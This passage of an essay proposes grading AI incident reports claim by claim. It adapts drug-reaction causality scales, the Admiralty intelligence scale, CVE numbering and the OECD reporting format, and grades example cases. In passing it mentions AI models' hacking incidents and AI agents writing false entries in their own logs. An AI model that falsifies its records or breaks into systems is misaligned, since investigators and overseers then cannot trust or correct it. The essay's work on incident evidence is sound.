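| Did the reaction vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Did the harm vary with the amount of use? |
| Has the patient reacted to similar drugs before? | +1 | 0 | Has the same user or site had similar trouble before? |
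| Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | Does objective evidence confirm the harm? |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and anything lower "doubtful".

Suppose Acme's software really was guiding the arm in the invented accident near Leeds. The injury followed the arm's movement (2 points), and a hospital note confirms it (1 point). If nobody outside Acme has the logs, the other answers are unknown and the case scores 3, or "possible". With the logs, engineers can show that the software ordered the arm to close (1 point) and does so again when they replay the camera images (2 points). They can also show that an older program doesn't close the arm on the same images (1 point) and that nobody touched the joystick (2 points). This evidence raises the score for the same accident to 9, or "definite".

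Naranjo and colleagues chose the weights for adverse drug reactions, so these totals only illustrate the method. The questions apply well to AI incidents, particularly the one about other causes, which newspaper reports of AI failures often don't address.

### Withdrawing a drug and replaying a log

Stopping a drug and giving it again are strong tests of whether it caused a reaction, because they compare the same patient on and off the drug. Withdrawing an AI system can provide a similar test when the harm is ongoing. For example, a benefits agency that suspects its software is underpaying people can return to manual calculation and see whether the underpayments stop. Withdrawal can't test the cause of a one-time event such as a car crash.

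Replaying a logged input resembles giving a patient a drug again, but it is much safer. Another dose may injure the patient, whereas Anthropic could replay its models' hacking incidents many times in a simulation without breaking into anything.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same input can produce different answers, which makes replays harder to interpret. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer 2 per cent of the time, twenty replays will all be harmless about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). An investigator would need about 150 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once, so a few harmless replays don't rule out that the system gave it.

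The company may also have retired the version involved, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. Even if the model is still available, its answer may have depended on hidden instructions, stored memories of the user or a web page that has since changed. A drug company can keep a sample from the same batch of tablets, but an AI developer would have to preserve both the model and all the information it had access to.

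Replay also tests only the software. It can show that a chatbot would encourage a suicidal user again, but not what that user would have done without the encouragement. When harm depends on a person's decision, applying the but-for test still requires judgement.

### How consistently doctors use the scales

Naranjo and colleagues tested their method on 63 suspected reactions. Two physicians and four pharmacists first sorted the cases into the categories by ordinary judgement, and agreement between pairs of raters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Six weeks later they sorted the same cases using the points, and kappa rose to between 0.69 and 0.86.

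Later results are less encouraging. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues compared the WHO-UMC system with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from Naranjo's questions, in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (2017). Four experienced raters in Cape Town judged 48 cases, with two raters applying each method to each case. Pairs agreed exactly on 34 cases with the looser WHO-UMC categories (kappa 0.61) but on only 22 with the flowchart (kappa 0.27). In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, the tool's developers had reported a kappa of 0.43 with seven raters and 37 published cases.

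The Cape Town raters were unsure how to proceed when the patient had died or the doctors had not stopped the drug. All four also felt that the flowchart led them towards "probable" when they thought a case was "definite". The sample was small, but the findings are a reason not to assume that a points system will make AI archives more consistent.

Missing information is a bigger obstacle. *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions* (Murali, Suppes and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85 per cent of the time. *A study of agreement between the Naranjo algorithm and WHO-UMC criteria* (Belhekar, Taur and Munshi, 2014) graded 913 reactions at an Indian hospital, and 99.2 per cent came out as "possible" on the Naranjo scale. A scale that puts nearly every case in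 one category is of little use to a reader. These raters had medical records, and an editor with three newspaper articles would probably have to answer "unknown" even more often.

### Rating the source and the story separately

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty scale during the Second World War, and NATO has adopted it. Icard (2024) explains in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* that an officer gives each message a letter for its source and a number for its content, and must judge the two independently.

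| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: independent sources confirm it |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true; unconfirmed, but consistent with other information |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true; agrees with some other information |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true; possible, but there is no other information on the subject |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable; other information contradicts it |
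| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The rogue drone story shows the advantage of two ratings. Colonel Hamilton was in charge of the US Air Force's AI testing, so an editor might reasonably have rated him B. But the content would have been a 4, because nobody else had reported the test. Readers who saw "B4" would have known that a good source had given an unconfirmed account. When Hamilton withdrew the story, the 4 would have become a 5.

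The scale also handles copied news properly. Content earns a 1 only if independent sources confirm it, so ten rewrites of one agency report don't count. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces a note that an F means only that the source has no reporting history, which is true of most people who report an AI incident. A warehouse worker who posts about an injury for the first time should get an F rather than an E, and the content can still rate highly if a hospital note supports it.

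However, a single letter grade per source is too crude for companies. Acme probably knows better than anyone which software its arm was running, but it has a reason to blame the operator. Its statement about the software version therefore deserves more trust than its statement about the cause.

In practice, officers have not kept their ratings of a source's reliability and a report's credibility separate. Icard reports that in 695 ratings from US Army field exercises, 87 per cent paired matching ranks such as A1, B2 or C3, and B2 alone made up three quarters. Some matching is natural because reliable sources tend to send true reports, but the officers' credibility ratings also differed from their instructor's about 49 per cent of the time. In another study, officers took "probable" to mean anything from a 10 to a 99 per cent chance. An AI archive should therefore define its grades by the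 evidence required, such as two independent sources, rather than by words like "probable".

### Numbering software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a unique number, so that software makers, security firms and newspapers can refer to the same flaw. Authorised organisations, often including the software's maker, issue the numbers. A record normally identifies the product and the affected versions. It can be tagged "disputed" if someone contests the flaw, and a rejected record keeps its number but is marked as rejected.

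A CVE number doesn't mean that anyone has exploited the flaw or been harmed by it, so the programme is a better model for AI hazards than for AI incidents. Incident archives would still benefit from its practice of keeping rejected records under their original numbers, because a researcher with an old copy of the data could look up a number and see that editors had since rejected the case. The AIID already does something similar with duplicates. Atherton and McGregor explain that when editors merge two records, the old number redirects to the surviving one.

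Other parts of the programme are harder to apply to AI. Security researchers can often test a reported flaw on their own copy of the affected version, but many AI systems run only on the developer's servers, may change without a new version number, and fail only some of the time. A discriminatory decision may also result from how a customer uses a system, which no single patch will fix.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, requires source evidence for each case, along with a record of the agent's autonomy, its tools, how the failure began and what the safeguards did. CVE numbers are optional, and a missing one does not count as evidence that there was no flaw.

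### What the OECD's 29 criteria record

In March 2025 the OECD published a common format for AI incident reports, meant for both voluntary and compulsory schemes. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four existing frameworks, including the AIID and a portal for product recalls. They kept 10 that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 that filled gaps. The OECD's policy database lists the result, the *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, as non-binding.

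Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: title, description, the system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. None of the 29 records how strong the evidence is, though five come close.

| Criterion | Mandatory? | What it contributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system relates to the incident | Yes | The submitter's view of the cause | The grounds for that view |
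| Submitter's role and affiliation | Yes | Help in judging the source | A rating of the source |
| Supporting material | Yes | The evidence itself | Which claim each item supports |
| Name and version of the system | No | Information needed for a replay | How the submitter knows |
| Steps to reproduce the incident | No | The nearest thing to giving a drug again | Whether anyone has tried them |

The first criterion is the weakest point. A submitter can choose "direct cause", "contributing factor", "human error" and several other links, but not "suspected" or "unknown". Someone who only suspects the system has to explain this under "other" or pick a cause. The system's name is optional, so a submitter can complete a report saying that AI directly caused a death without identifying the AI. Leaving the name optional is reasonable because people often don't know which system made a decision about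 them, but the form should also let them say that the cause is suspected or unknown.

Perset and colleagues define a data format that reporting schemes may adapt, so a national authority could add a grade for each claim and still use the framework. Agarwal and Nene's proposed 30-field format would need the same addition.

### Proposals from 2026

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main reporting forms and finds that they treat causes very differently. The European Commission's draft template for serious incidents initially requests only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, leaving firm conclusions to a final report. The OECD's form and a proposal from CSET request detailed causal information from the start. Sidhu and colleagues favour reporting in stages and would require reporters to mark their answers as known,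 estimated or unknown.

This improvement would be easy to make, and it would address the lack of an "unknown" option in the OECD's list. But reporters would be judging their own claims. A company could mark "operator error" as known, and readers would not learn whether anyone else had checked.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a comparison of security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, grades each important claim by its source:

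- **Level A** is primary evidence from a party to the incident, a technical report, a regulator or a standards body.
- **Level B** is reputable reporting that clearly attributes the claim.
- **Level C** is inference, unverified synthesis or wording found only in an AI-generated answer. It may raise questions but cannot establish facts.

The method guards against what the study calls "source laundering", in which a chatbot puts a publisher's name beside a paragraph without showing which sentence the publisher supports. But it gives a company's account of its own failure the same Level A rating as a regulator's finding, which is a weakness. Anthropic's first explanation of its models' break-ins would have been Level A evidence, but the company withdrew it two months later. The levels measure how close a source was to the event but not how independent it was, which a reader also needs to know.

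### Four cases graded claim by claim

The following table uses elements of several of these methods. "Confirmed" means physical evidence, system records or at least two independent sources support a claim. "Probable" means the evidence for the claim is good and other explanations are unlikely. "Alleged" means someone has made or implied the claim, but no independent source has confirmed it. "Contradicted" means better evidence weighs against the claim, or its only source has withdrawn it.

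The lawsuit is a typical example rather than a particular case. In it, parents are suing a chatbot company after their child's suicide, the complaint quotes saved conversations, and no court has ruled. The Spring crash appears twice, and its system is Tesla's Autopilot.

| Case | Event | System involved | Contribution | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan robot death, 1984 | Confirmed | Confirmed | Probable | Confirmed |
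| Spring crash, April 2021 | Confirmed | Alleged | Alleged | Confirmed |
| Spring crash, after the NTSB's 2023 report | Confirmed | Contradicted | Contradicted | Confirmed |
| Drone attack on its operator, after the correction | Contradicted | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Chatbot lawsuit | Probable | Probable | Alleged | Confirmed |

The grades are illustrative, and another editor might set some of them one step higher or lower. The Michigan robot's contribution to the death is only "probable" because, without an autopsy, nobody can fully rule out that the man collapsed before the robot pinned him. The conversations in the lawsuit are "probable" because the company could check them against its own records, so the parents would be taking a great risk if they had invented them.

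A single "verified" label would work badly for these cases. If it required only that the event and the harm were real, it would apply to the Michigan death and both versions of the Spring crash, even though the crash no longer counted as an AI incident by 2023. If it required all four claims to be confirmed, no case would qualify, including one that federal investigators had examined on site.

Separate grades also help investigators decide what evidence to look for next. In April 2021, it was still unclear whether Autopilot had been on in the Spring crash, and investigators could use the car's data to find out. In the lawsuit, hardly anyone doubts that the child used the chatbot, but its effect is disputed, so the court needs the full conversations and the child's medical history.

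The grades still need careful reading, because an AI incident requires all four claims to be true. If the event is 90 per cent likely, and each further claim is 90 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent.

### Would stricter rules do more harm than good?

Critics of strict rules can point out that early warnings are usually weak, yet drug monitoring depends on them. According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a safety signal typically takes more than one report. The centre then judges the whole series by the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to decide whether a link is causal. Three "possible" cases of liver failure on the same drug may justify an inquiry that none would justify alone, but the centre would miss the pattern if it discarded each report for lack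 of proof.

Mengesha and colleagues also argue for tolerating some overcounting, because so many harms go unreported that even a database which overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This holds as long as the real cases missing from the database outnumber the false or duplicate ones in it. That is plausible for chatbots that give bad advice, but much less so for military drones that attack their operators, because a single false report could be the only entry.

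Strict rules also favour whoever holds the logs. In the Leeds example, the worker could prove a "possible" case, but only Acme had the logs needed to make it "definite". A company could keep every complaint weak by refusing to share its records. An archive could address this by recording which evidence is missing. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) proposes a format for studying AI losses that lists the publicly available evidence beside the evidence an insurance claim would need. Such a list could show that a case was weak because the company had not released its logs.

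Better logs would also help. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing agents' records so that later tampering would show. Such storage would help investigators catch a company that edits its logs after an accident, but not an agent that writes a false entry in the first place, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

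Companies' own monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Abraham and colleagues suggest that governments support independent databases to cross-check what industry reports. Accepting only log evidence would make that check much less useful.

A more practical objection is the time that grading takes. Belhekar and colleagues needed about four minutes to grade a case with the WHO-UMC system and ten with the Naranjo scale. At ten minutes for each of the four claims, the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026 would take about 99 hours, or roughly one working day a week. Grading the OECD monitor's 30 entries a day would take 20 hours daily. The hospital reports were also already complete, whereas an editor of AI incidents would first have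 to find the court filing or telephone the depot. Volunteers could not do that for every entry, but they could do it for deaths and for cases that researchers cite often, and check a random sample of the rest. Agarwal and Nene have already called for regular quality audits.

The obvious compromise is to keep weak reports and grade the strength of their evidence. Early warnings would stay in the archive, reports from families without logs would still be considered, and editors without time to assess a report could mark it "not yet graded".

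However, people who use the data may ignore the grades. Belhekar and colleagues note that several studies count every reaction graded "possible" or higher as a drug reaction. On the Naranjo scale, that threshold would have included more than 99 per cent of their cases. Researchers who want a large sample of AI incidents will be tempted to use the same threshold.

An archive could make it harder to quote a total without its grades by always publishing the two together. Its front page might read "40 reports, 9 with a probable or confirmed contribution" instead of "40 chatbot incidents". Someone could still quote only the 40, but anyone who checked the source would see the 9 next to it.
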